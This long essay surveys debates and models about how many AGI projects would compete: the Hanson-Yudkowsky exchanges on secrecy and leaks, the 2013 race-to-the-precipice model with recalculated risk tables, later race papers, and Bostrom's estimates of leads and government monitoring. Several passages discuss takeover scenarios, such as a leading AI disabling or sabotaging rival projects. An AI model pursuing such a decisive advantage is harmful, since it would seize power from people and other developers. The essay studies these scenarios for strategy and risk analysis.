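In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", a post from early December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that AI projects couldn't share what their programs had learned. He started from the AI programs of the day. A programmer writing a new chess program could get a database of past games, but that was raw data. Nobody sold what another program had learned in a form that a new program could use directly. It was easier to give the new program some standard examples and let it learn everything again.

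He thought the reason was the variety of designs. Even two copies of the same program that saw an apple for the first time would form separate concepts of it, in effect thinking in different languages. They could build a common vocabulary by looking at the same things, but that would take work, and the work would be immense for two programs with different architectures. When he looked at the designs at AGI conferences, he found it hard to imagine any two of them trading what they had learned.

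The same obstacle applies to improvements in code. An AI can change its own program far more easily than it can adapt that change to a program with a different structure. AIs sophisticated enough to understand and translate each other's algorithms could do AI research themselves, and by then, Yudkowsky argued, a takeoff would probably have begun, making it too late for projects to trade improvements. Each project would keep its own gains and the further gains they led to.

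The argument assumes many projects. If there were only a few, or if they all used the same design, there would be no barrier between them to explain. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species, whose members share genes with each other but not with other species. He was therefore explaining how one project could get ahead of many others.

He allowed some exceptions. Programs built to a common design could trade improvements with some effort, and a sufficiently general new algorithm might be worth selling to anyone. He also argued that sharing among AIs would do little to help people, because their brains can't take in the improvements. On that view, a world with many successful AIs could be as dangerous as a world with one.

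Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that almost every new technology first appears in a wide variety of forms, such as steam-powered cars or mail sent through pneumatic tubes. Then people learn what works, popular approaches attract more users, and competitors settle on common standards. Those that keep unusual standards tend to become marginal. He thought AI researchers neglected compatibility because they cared more about writing papers than building real systems, and that commercial developers would take it more seriously. He expected that loners who started from scratch would rarely beat established groups that pooled their improvements.

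At the Jane Street debate, Hanson used the analogy of cars again. The first inventors could build whatever they liked, but once there is an industry, a car has to suit the existing roads, filling stations and repair shops. Yudkowsky then summarized their disagreement quite fairly. He expected AI to begin with a one-of-a-kind prototype, which a research project would build partly from published ideas and perhaps published code, while Hanson expected a large industry in which everyone slowly got better.

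Both views are consistent with the incompatible AGI designs of 2008. The dispute is over whether somebody builds a self-improving AI before or after the field settles on common methods. Convergence would reduce the number of different designs but could increase the number of contenders, because a newcomer who adopts the standard benefits from everyone's earlier work. The eccentric projects would suffer most, and might continue as declared projects long after they had lost any real chance.

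### Secrets and leaks

Rivals can use common methods to catch up only if they can find out what the leader has done. When a questioner at Jane Street asked why a team wouldn't release partial results, Yudkowsky said that the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish. The questioner asked whether the team in the basement would then release nothing until it was ready to take over the world. Yudkowsky agreed and said they weren't planning to have any windows in the basement. The audience laughed, but the plan fit his other views. He later said that he would prefer more secrecy generally, since it favours local concentrations of intelligence, and that this made him feel slightly better about the outcome.

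Hanson thought that secrets would leak anyway. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that departing employees will take its ideas with them, and in return it learns from other companies' former employees. Firms make the same bargain when they send people to conferences. Yudkowsky objected that these leaks are a side effect, and he couldn't think of any group of firms that deliberately traded research with each other while keeping it from outsiders. He thought research was either published or proprietary, with little in between. But Hanson's argument doesn't need deliberate trading, since accidental leaks also help other firms catch up.

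Yudkowsky claimed that firms could keep secrets if they were willing to spend a bit more money. Hanson asked why they didn't. Yudkowsky mentioned the US National Security Agency, which does keep secrets. This example is weak support for his argument because the NSA is a very large government agency, and he had just said that he wasn't very afraid of governments as developers of AI. If only organisations like the NSA can keep an important secret for years, a small private team loses one of its advantages.

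Hanson also pointed out that a team with thirty insights unknown to its rivals may not have much of a lead, since the rivals may have thirty that it lacks. A team is more likely to be far ahead if only one insight matters and no other team has found it.

An audience member raised the difficulty for Yudkowsky's side that a single key idea is in some ways easier to leak than a vast database of connected knowledge. One employee can remember ten insights and take them to a competitor, but couldn't do the same with the thousands of adjustments that make a mature product work. If insights are few and compact, a small team can find them, but a competitor can also learn them easily. Hanson broke in with "But when?", then said that the timescale of the leak wasn't the issue and answered with his point about thirty insights on each side. Timing could still matter a great deal to the leader, who might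 need to keep the secret only briefly, because a leak after the takeoff would be too late to help anyone.

How long the secret has to last depends on the speed of the takeoff. Yudkowsky often spoke of weeks, but he wrote in December 2008 that a takeoff of two years would serve his argument just as well. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. A slower takeoff gives rivals more time to copy or attack the work, so it needs much better secrecy.

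### What makes the best competitor pull away

Hanson's most useful contribution on the number of projects to expect may be "Friendliness Factors", a short post from November 2008. He imagined several firms competing to make the next generation of a product, such as a lawnmower or a phone, and asked what determines how much better the best one is than the second-best, the average or the worst. The version in the book lists fifteen factors. Some are familiar from any market, such as unequal resources, legal barriers, or earlier wins that make the next one easier. Four bear directly on how many contenders to expect.

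Hanson wrote that with more competitors, the best is less far ahead of the second-best but further ahead of the average. In a field of forty projects, at least one other project would probably be close to the leader, while the typical project would be far behind. A large number of attempts is therefore a reason to expect several contenders, though far fewer contenders than attempts. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman later gave a formula for the leader's margin in their model of a race.

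The rule depends on how ability is distributed. It holds if ability has a ceiling and the best teams are all close to it. If ability follows an exponential distribution, with many mediocre teams and a few outstanding ones, the average gap between the best two is the same for forty teams as for six. If brilliance is rarer and more extreme than that, the gap grows with the number of teams. Yudkowsky's talk of rare genius fits this last case best, so he could accept Hanson's factor and still expect a runaway leader.

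Hanson called a design **lumpy** if its quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. The lumpier the design, the more the competitors differ. This is the general form of the dispute over ten insights or thousands. Suppose, as a made-up example, that forty teams each have an even chance of finding any given insight, independently of the others. If there are ten insights, an average team finds five and the best team will typically have eight, or 60 per cent more. If there are a thousand, an average team finds 500 and the best will have about 535, only 7 per cent more.

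With ten insights, there is also about a four per cent chance that one of the forty teams has the complete set. With a thousand, no team has a realistic chance of completing the set alone, and they would all have to pool their work. But even when progress is as lumpy as in the ten-insight case, there is usually more than one contender, because the second-best team will often have eight insights too. One team can be far ahead only if the insights are few and hard to find, or if each one helps the team find the next.

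The more that leaks let competitors learn about each other's work, the more they copy the best projects, and the smaller the differences between projects become. This increases the number of contenders without anyone starting a new project. If copying is much easier than discovery, leaks can also reduce the advantage of being first to almost nothing.

Leaks help competitors more when projects share standards and design features, because competitors can then understand and use what leaks out. A leaked idea is of little use to a project whose design can't incorporate it, which was Yudkowsky's point about incompatible AIs. If most projects converge on one approach, the same leak could let dozens of them catch up with the leader.

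Yudkowsky agreed that all the factors on the list mattered and suggested several more. One was variety in the competitors' designs, which would counteract shared standards. Another, which got most of his attention, was how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He also thought that competitors share less when they want different things, or when they care mainly about being first to reach "the Holy Grail". The desire to be first makes it risky to extrapolate from ordinary industries, because firms that tolerate leaks when a few points of market share are at stake may stop publishing when they believe the winner takes everything.

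Hanson supported his expectations with history. He thought each great transition had spread its gains more equally than the one before. The first humans displaced their closest relatives, who could neither copy them nor trade with them. When farming spread, about half of the change came from farmers taking over new land and half from neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from its early part in the Industrial Revolution but didn't take over the world. Hanson attributed the trend mainly to information leaking more easily, helped by shared standards. Three events are a small sample, and Yudkowsky thought AI would resemble the arrival of humans more than the arrival of industry. If so, the most relevant example would be the oldest, which was also the most unequal.

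The list led Hanson to advice that conflicts with Yudkowsky's plan. He wrote that anyone who worries that one competitor will dominate the rest should promote the factors that keep competitors close together, including leaks and common standards. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he thought one project would win anyway and hoped it would be a careful one. Each policy makes sense only if its proponent is right about how likely a single winner is.

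### A small chance worth some work

At Jane Street, Hanson said that there was a small chance of the basement scenario, that it was worth looking into and protecting against, and that he was glad Yudkowsky was working on it. He worried that other scenarios would get too little attention because this one made such a good story. Before the debate, 45 audience members sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, so about twenty people had stopped taking a side. The two men continued to disagree, and GreaterWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists further exchanges in 2014 and 2017.

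Hanson even described one way a single group might pull ahead. He thought AI would most likely come from whole-brain emulation, scanning a human brain in detail and running a model of it on a computer. An emulation doesn't work at all until it is right, and then it works as well as a person, which is the kind of sharp threshold Yudkowsky's argument depends on. The outcome would depend on which of the necessary technologies was ready last. If it was the model of the brain cells, nobody could tell when somebody would succeed, and with cheap computers the first group could quickly make a great many copies. Hanson considered that relatively unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive at that point. If scanning came last, he expected a big consortium to form and do the final scan.

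## Racing to the Precipice, 2013: a model with two teams and with five

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly by analogy about how far ahead one project could get. The race model that Armstrong and colleagues published in October 2013 uses formulas instead. The number of teams is a variable, so a reader can see how changing it affects the risk.

### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

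The value of µ determines how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one unit. If µ is 10, teams typically differ in ability by several units, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest if it takes no precautions and the strongest takes all of them.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

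In the model, only the winning team's precautions affect the chance of an accident, so extra teams can add danger only by changing how many precautions the winner takes.

### How much safety the teams choose

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium at three levels of information. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. At the lowest level of information, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They admitted that this may seem unusual, but thought it close to the state of AI research at the time, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

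Since the teams have no information to tell them apart, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, and its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains εes/µ. But its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε, which matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

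es/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en).

If µ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

The number of teams affects this result by changing the expected loss from cutting safety. Cutting safety by ε improves a team's odds of winning by ε/µ however many rivals it has. With more rivals, though, the team is less likely to be the one whose AI goes wrong, so its expected loss from the same cut is smaller.

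With private information, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Weaker teams have to take more risks. A team with capability x chooses safety x/k, where k = 1 + e(n − 1), or complete safety if x is at least k.

With public information, every team knows every other team's capability, and only the top two teams matter. If the leader is ahead by ∆ and chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − ∆, so winning would be worth less than s − ∆ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the runner-up has no reason to challenge as long as s is no more than ∆/e. The leader chooses exactly that level, or complete safety if the gap is at least e.

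Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the total risk of disaster:

| What teams know | Risk of disaster | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en) | µ < en |
| Nothing | 0 | µ ≥ en |
| Own capability | 1 − µn/((n + 1)k) | µ < k |
| Own capability | (k/µ)ⁿ/(n + 1) | µ ≥ k |
| All capabilities | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | µ < e |
| All capabilities | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) | µ ≥ e |

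### Two teams, five teams and fifty

The formulas in "Racing to the Precipice" work for any number of teams from two upwards, but the graphs show only two and five. Armstrong and colleagues chose those cases as illustrations. They didn't forecast how many teams would race or argue that five was a likely maximum, so the paper isn't evidence that they expected two to five AGI projects.

It is easy to put a larger number into the formulas. The paper prints no numerical results of this kind, so the figures below are new calculations, for µ = 2 and e = 1:

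| Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

In the model, two teams with no information face zero risk, but adding a third raises it to 0.33. Information changes the risk a lot when there are two teams but hardly at all when there are fifty, because all three formulas approach 1 − µ/(en) as the number of teams grows.

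Most of the risk also comes from the first few teams. With public information, going from two teams to five adds about 0.25 to the risk, and the next forty-five teams together add only 0.29. If the model is roughly right, expecting two teams when there are five is a much more serious mistake than expecting forty-seven when there are fifty.

The number of teams, n, shouldn't include declared projects with no real chance of winning. With public information, adding a team that everyone knows is weak changes nothing, because the leader only has to worry about the runner-up.

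### When an extra team makes the race safer

Extra teams can lower the risk when teams have private information. Armstrong and colleagues illustrated this exception with a graph that compares two teams with five at an enmity of 0.5.

The exception is limited. A new calculation from the formula, with µ = 4 and e = 0.5, gives a risk of about 0.047 with two teams and 0.040 with five, so five teams are slightly safer than two. The risk is lowest with four teams, at 0.031. With six it is 0.064, which is higher than with two, and with fifty it is 0.85.

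Extra teams make a weak winner less likely, but they also make every team less careful, because k rises with n. In this example, with five teams, a team chooses complete safety if its capability is at least 3. With fifty teams, it would need at least 25.5, but the maximum is 4, so even the strongest team chooses less than complete safety.

The exception also holds only when ability matters a great deal. Five teams are safer than two only if µ is above about 3.8 at an enmity of 0.5, or above about 7.3 at an enmity of 1. For any fixed µ and any enmity above zero, adding enough teams makes disaster almost certain. The result therefore doesn't support a crowded race, though it does mean that a fourth team is no cause for worry in some circumstances.

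### How far ahead the leader is

The model also gives the leader's expected margin. The chance that the best team is more than d ahead of the second-best is (1 − d/µ)ⁿ. Adding up these chances for all values of d from 0 to µ gives the average gap:

µ/(n + 1).

The n teams' capabilities divide the range from 0 to µ into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, and one of those pieces is the leader's margin over the second-best team. For µ = 2, the average margin is 0.67 with two teams, 0.33 with five and 0.04 with fifty. Hanson expected the best competitor to be less far ahead of the second-best when there were more competitors, and this is an exact version of that idea. It also explains the public-information results, since a smaller margin leaves the leader less room to be careful.

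But the formula assumes that capabilities are spread evenly up to a ceiling. If they follow an exponential distribution instead, the average gap doesn't shrink as teams are added. With public information, e = 1 and an average capability of 1 as before, the risk of disaster is about 0.37 whether there are two teams or fifty. With no information, safety doesn't depend on the number of teams either.

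This seriously weakens the general claim that extra teams add danger. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky that the necessary talent is extremely rare could accept the rest of the model and still not care much how many teams were competing.

### Merging teams or sharing the prize

Armstrong and colleagues recommended mergers to reduce the number of teams. Their suggestions for reducing enmity included building trust, sharing discoveries and joint projects. Splitting a team up would help only in very specific situations, and someone would have to make sure that the separated teams didn't remember each other's capabilities.

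In the worked example with public information, reducing the number of teams from five to two lowers the risk from 0.67 to 0.42. Reducing it from fifty to forty barely changes the risk, from 0.96 to 0.95. Mergers therefore help most when there are few teams.

These figures compare two separate races, with new capabilities drawn for every team in each, so a merger between particular teams can have a different effect. If the third and fourth teams merge and the new team is only as good as the better of them, the leader is no safer, because the runner-up is still just as close. To widen the gap, the leader would have to merge with the runner-up. That merger would help most, but it may also be the hardest to arrange, because those two teams have the most to lose by giving up their independence.

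*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes a similar argument for consolidation. It assumes that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms split the same total resources, they devote a larger share to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. The paper concludes that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, but not all. Unlike the 2013 paper, it accounts for the resources a firm brings to a merger.

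The teams could also stay separate and share the prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack applied the 2013 model to a proposal that AI firms promise to donate much of any extremely large profits. One firm still wins, but losing is less bad for the others, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If the firms valued the donations as highly as their own profits, a promise to donate half would cut enmity by half.

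In the example with five teams and public information, halving enmity lowers the risk from 0.67 to 0.45, almost as much as cutting the number of teams to two. A pledge to share a windfall may be easier to arrange than three mergers, but the firms have to believe it will be kept. Bova and colleagues note that an enormous windfall might make a company powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and avoid paying.

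### Luck, unequal teams and several winners

The 2013 model assumes that all teams draw their capabilities from the same range and feel the same enmity. Exactly one team wins, nobody enters during the race, and nobody copies the leader's work. Armstrong and colleagues knew the model was simple and suggested refinements such as uncertain information about capabilities, unequal enmity, or a race that develops over time. Later models have changed most of these assumptions, though often for only two competitors.

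In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A higher score improves a state's chances, and how much it does so depends on how decisive the race is. In a perfectly decisive race, the higher score always wins, and the paper's formulas for public information reduce to those of the 2013 model.

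They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when a race is highly decisive. In one of their examples, public information becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 in the score gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning. In less decisive races, it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. Early AGI projects disagreed about what would work, so they were presumably in a less decisive race, and the 2013 warning about information may not have applied to them.

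Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, which would make sense if both states ran dangerous tests during the race. The risk is then higher, because each state bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness. The 2013 model counts only the winner's safety, so it may understate the danger from several active projects.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a leader and a weaker rival that may catch up. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the rival isn't very capable, the rival doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A weak competitor may therefore add little danger while it stays behind, which supports distinguishing contenders from other projects.

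In *Racing to the Precipice*, a runner-up that is far enough behind decides that winning isn't worth the recklessness it would take. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. The researchers hadn't registered this hypothesis in advance, and the game was short and had only one rival per player, so the result only hints that the second-placed team could be more dangerous than the model implies.

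Other models divide the race into many steps. In *To regulate or not* (2019), each team chooses at every step whether to follow safety procedures or skip them to move faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same kind of race, and two teams that always follow safety procedures finish together and split the prize. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a two-company race to any number of companies. A safe step moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and tied leaders share the prize.

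These models allow for several leaders, which the 2013 model can't represent. But in the 2019 and 2026 versions, the risk from unsafe work falls on the company that does it, so these versions are better suited to studying why a company would risk its own future than why a group of companies would risk everyone's.

### Races in which teams can stop or copy

For given values of n, µ and e, the 2013 model gives a single level of risk at each level of information. When competitors can change their speed as they go, more than one level of risk can be possible. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. If the hazard is neither very low nor very high, both racing and joint restraint can be equilibria, so knowing the number of firms isn't enough to predict how dangerous the race will be.

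It also matters whether the firms can see each other stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a race in which the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, and each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. When firms can't monitor each other perfectly, the race becomes a war of attrition. Monitoring gets harder as the number of firms grows, so an agreement that works for two might fail for ten, even if all ten wanted to stop.

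Copying can change the effect of the number of competitors more sharply. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several AI laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. If the total hazard at a given level of research doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, adding another makes each laboratory race harder. In the paper's main example, three laboratories take 18 months to go from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit.

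If every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would all slow down to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead of the others and each would bear all the danger its own research added. This gives some support to Hanson's advice to encourage leaks and common standards, at least in an ideal case. Gan points out that real releases come late and that laboratories keep some of their research private. The months are illustrative and the three laboratories come from another group's scenario, so they are not a forecast, and neither are the two and five teams of 2013.

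The effect of adding a team can also depend on who joins. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can sometimes improve welfare by entering the race. In the 2013 model, a new team draws its ability from the same range as the others and is just as hostile, so the model can represent a careful public project only as another ordinary competitor.

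## Superintelligence and the strategy writing that followed, 2014 to 2019

The 2013 race model leaves open how large the teams are and how one of them comes to lead. Bostrom, one of its three authors, took up both questions in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether one project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future, and how large that project would be. He gave no figure for the number of AGI projects, whether attempts or contenders, but he did estimate how far ahead the leaders of earlier technology races had been, and his examples imply something about how many serious rivals to expect.

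### Large programmes and lone hackers

Bostrom considered several ways to reach superintelligence, an intellect far better than any human's in nearly every field, and thought most of them would be expensive enough to keep the number of contenders low. Whole-brain emulation calls for many kinds of expertise and a lot of equipment. A small biotechnology firm might invent a drug or two, but reaching superintelligence by enhancing human brains or linking them to computers would take many inventions and many tests. He thought this would probably need the backing of an industrial sector or a well-funded national programme. Making organisations and networks intelligent enough would involve much of the world economy.

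He found AI harder to judge. It might need a very large research programme or only a small group, and he didn't rule out a lone hacker. A system with many parts, which people must tune to work together and then load with custom-made knowledge, would probably need a big project. But if a seed AI works as soon as somebody gets a few basic principles right, a small team or even one person could build it. Hanson expected something like the first design and Yudkowsky something like the second. Bostrom didn't choose between them.

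Bostrom thought a small project was more likely to make the final breakthrough if most earlier progress was in the open literature or in open-source software. But as with Yudkowsky's basement team, its rivals would be close too, because they could use the same work.

Bostrom also considered computing costs. In 2014, a small project could fairly easily get more computing power by spending a thousand times more or by waiting a few years for prices to fall. But he thought the first machine to reach the human level might come from a large project that already used expensive supercomputers and had no cheap way to expand. Small teams couldn't afford to enter such a field, though he raised the possibility to explain why nobody could rule out a slow takeoff.

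When Bostrom asked how "large" the successful project would be, he meant how many people's wishes would control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. Scientists and engineers designed the bomb, but they answered to the military, the military to the government, and the government ultimately to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. A government that took over an AI laboratory would make it much larger in this sense, even if it hired no more engineers.

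### Six races with the same two leaders

To estimate how far ahead a leading project might be, Bostrom looked at earlier technologies. China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, but such gaps have narrowed as knowledge has spread faster. For the twentieth century he compiled the dates at which ten countries acquired six technologies, and estimated the gap between the leader and the runner-up. The first three countries in each race were:

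| Technology | First | Second | Gap | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
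| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

The 36 months for the fusion bomb don't fit the Soviet date of 1953. They presumably run to November 1955, when the Soviet Union first tested a hydrogen bomb of the modern two-stage kind.

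Bostrom concluded that strategically important projects typically have leads of a few months to a few years. He used only the gap between the first two countries, but the third-place dates are better evidence of the number of contenders. In all six races the same two countries came first and second, and no other country succeeded until at least five years after the leader. If AGI followed this pattern, there would be two contenders for the first few years and eventually perhaps ten successful projects.

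The evidence for that is poor. Bostrom chose technologies that the rival superpowers considered important for military or symbolic reasons, so unsurprisingly the superpowers came first. Every competitor was also a state, so the list is a weak guide to small private teams.

He suggested that mathematical discoveries might be a closer comparison to AI, since they don't need new physical infrastructure. Academic researchers discovered two of the main ideas in public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978. Cryptographers in a British government agency had known both since the early 1970s, but this became public only later. Anyone counting the groups working on the problem in 1975 would therefore have missed the agency, which had already solved it. Large software projects might be closer still, but their leads are hard to measure because companies release software in stages and competing products do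 different things.

Better surveillance could shrink a project's lead, but Bostrom doubted that leads would disappear. He expected some project to have better staff or luck, and thought a rival with a worse approach might need many months to switch. In KatjaGrace's reading group on this chapter, a participant named Larks asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't simply run it. Another participant answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might be written for different computing resources.

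### What a six-month lead is worth

If an AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a few days, a six-month lead is decisive however many rivals the leader has, but if the change takes decades, the same lead is trivial.

The outcome is harder to predict when the rise takes about a year. Bostrom pointed out that the leader can win decisively even if the runner-up starts its own takeoff before the leader has finished. In his example, an AI takes nine months to get from the human level to the "crossover", the point after which its own work contributes more to its improvement than anyone else's does, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If the runner-up starts six months after the leader, the leader finishes in month 12 and the runner-up reaches the crossover in month 15. Those three months may be enough for the leader to disable its competitor.

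The example depends on progress speeding up near the end. Bostrom defined the rate of improvement as the skilled effort applied to the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. In one of his illustrations, the AI's ability doubles every 18 months before the crossover, because resistance falls as ability rises. After the crossover, the AI adds its own growing effort, so the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and its ability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months.

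If a rival follows the same curve exactly six months later, it has 79 per cent of the leader's ability when the leader reaches the crossover. By the time the leader's ability has grown a thousandfold, the rival is still six months behind but has less than four times the ability the leader had at the crossover. The leader is then about 260 times more capable than the rival.

If ability had kept doubling every 18 months, the rival would have stayed at 79 per cent. The decisive lead comes entirely from the shape of the curve, and Bostrom warned that his curves were only illustrations and that many others were possible.

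The number of projects still matters indirectly, since a crowded field tends to have a closer runner-up. Suppose, as another made-up example, that each project would reach the human level at a random date within the same ten years. The chance that the runner-up starts its takeoff before the leader has finished would be:

| Length of takeoff | 2 projects | 6 projects | 40 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
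| One week | 0.4% | 1% | 7% |
| One year | 19% | 47% | 99% |
| Ten years | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Someone who expects a takeoff of one week can underestimate the number of projects by a factor of twenty and still be fairly confident that only one will matter. With a one-year takeoff, the same mistake changes the forecast completely. Bostrom's accelerating version of the one-year takeoff falls in between. The runner-up has to be within three months of the leader to reach the crossover in time, and the chance of that is 5 per cent with two projects, 14 per cent with six and 64 per cent with forty. This may be why Bostrom, who expected a fast or medium takeoff, discussed speed at length in Superintelligence and didn't try to count projects.

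Copying the leader would help the runner-up, but perhaps only if it stayed close. Bostrom compared the projects to racing cyclists, who are sheltered from the wind when they ride close behind the leader but lose that shelter if they fall too far back. Similarly, a project too far behind may not understand the leader's advances well enough to use them. A dominant leader might also sabotage its rivals or stop its own leaks, which would be easier if an AI did most of the work and there were no disgruntled employees for competitors to bribe.

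### Who might notice

Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff. He thought a powerful state might also try to acquire foreign projects, by means ranging from espionage and bribery to kidnapping and conquest, and might destroy those it couldn't acquire. If states behaved this way, the number of projects still competing near the takeoff would depend on how many governments could seize and protect one, rather than how many companies had started one.

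Bostrom wasn't sure that intelligence agencies would notice promising AI projects in time. In 2014 they didn't seem to be looking very hard, but he thought they would probably start once prestigious scientists believed that superintelligence might be near. An agency might only have to watch the several best-funded projects to keep track of the leader. Preventing all unauthorised work would be much harder, because AI research needed only a personal computer, and some of the theory only pen and paper.

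Still, he thought it wouldn't be too difficult to identify most of the capable people with a serious, long-standing interest in AGI, because they publish papers, speak at conferences, post on internet forums and write to each other. This is probably the chapter's best indication of how many people he had in mind. He gave no figure, but an agency can follow people this way only if there are few enough to list.

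Secret projects would be harder to find. A team could pass off its work as ordinary software development, and only a careful reading of the code would expose it. Such a reading takes highly skilled people, so an agency could check only a few suspects this way. Officials might also misunderstand what they saw, or avoid the subject because it had become associated with hype and charlatans. Even the Manhattan Project needed Leó Szilárd to persuade Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt.

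These doubts led Bostrom to suggest that activists might concentrate on planning for cases in which governments are not paying attention, even if the activists thought big players were more likely to end up in charge. His reason was that private individuals have the most influence in those cases. This advice makes the book harder to read as a forecast, because a writer who follows it will discuss small private teams more often than he expects them to win. KatjaGrace replied that activists could also try to change how likely the big players were to pay attention.

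Larks concluded more gloomily from the section on monitoring that a government unable to find every small team may prefer to start its own and try to build AGI first. In that case, fear of many hidden projects would lead the government to add at least one very large project.

### Joint projects and imaginary rivals

Countries could also agree to work together. Bostrom thought a well-funded international project would have a good chance of finishing first, especially if its rivals had to stay small and secret to escape detection. He mentioned the International Space Station, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider as precedents, but noted that countries had collaborated on those mainly to share costs. A country that thought it could build superintelligence alone might refuse to join, or join and use the shared ideas to speed up a secret project at home.

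The historical record suggested that governments have to trust each other before they will merge projects. At Reykjavík in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him, because the Americans wouldn't even share their technology for milking cows. During the Second World War, the United States worked on the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada but hid it from the Soviet Union, which was also an ally. On this evidence, governments would be more likely to merge projects within a close alliance than between hostile blocs. Such mergers could reduce a dozen national projects to two or three but leave the most dangerous rivalry in place.

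Bostrom returned to races in the book's fourteenth chapter, where he also described the 2013 model. He observed that a team may hurry because it fears being overtaken, even if it has no competitors. The Allies rushed to build the atomic bomb partly because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to building one. The pressure to cut corners therefore depends on how many rivals a team thinks it has, so an outsider who correctly counted the real ones could still misjudge the danger.

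Bostrom favoured collaboration because it would reduce haste, allow more safety work, make violent conflict less likely and help researchers share ideas about controlling a superintelligence. It would also tend to spread the benefits more evenly. He wanted developers to agree that superintelligence should serve all of humanity while nobody could be sure who would build it first.

### Whether one project could outpace the world

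Hanson thought *Superintelligence* had the same weakness as Yudkowsky's side of their debate. In 2014 he asked how one small project could improve its software faster than the rest of the world put together, when everyone else was also trying as hard as they could. He thought a system needs thousands of good modules to do well at a wide range of tasks, and would need much better versions of most of them to become a much better innovator. He didn't believe a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce that much innovation.

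A project that kept its discoveries to itself would also lose the income from selling them. Hanson compared the idea of a single all-powerful project to what someone in the year 1000 might have imagined on hearing that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal. That person might have pictured a blacksmith who forges himself an industry and stands in the town square waving it about, but industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. As in 2008, Hanson made an exception for whole-brain emulation and did not settle how many firms would compete.

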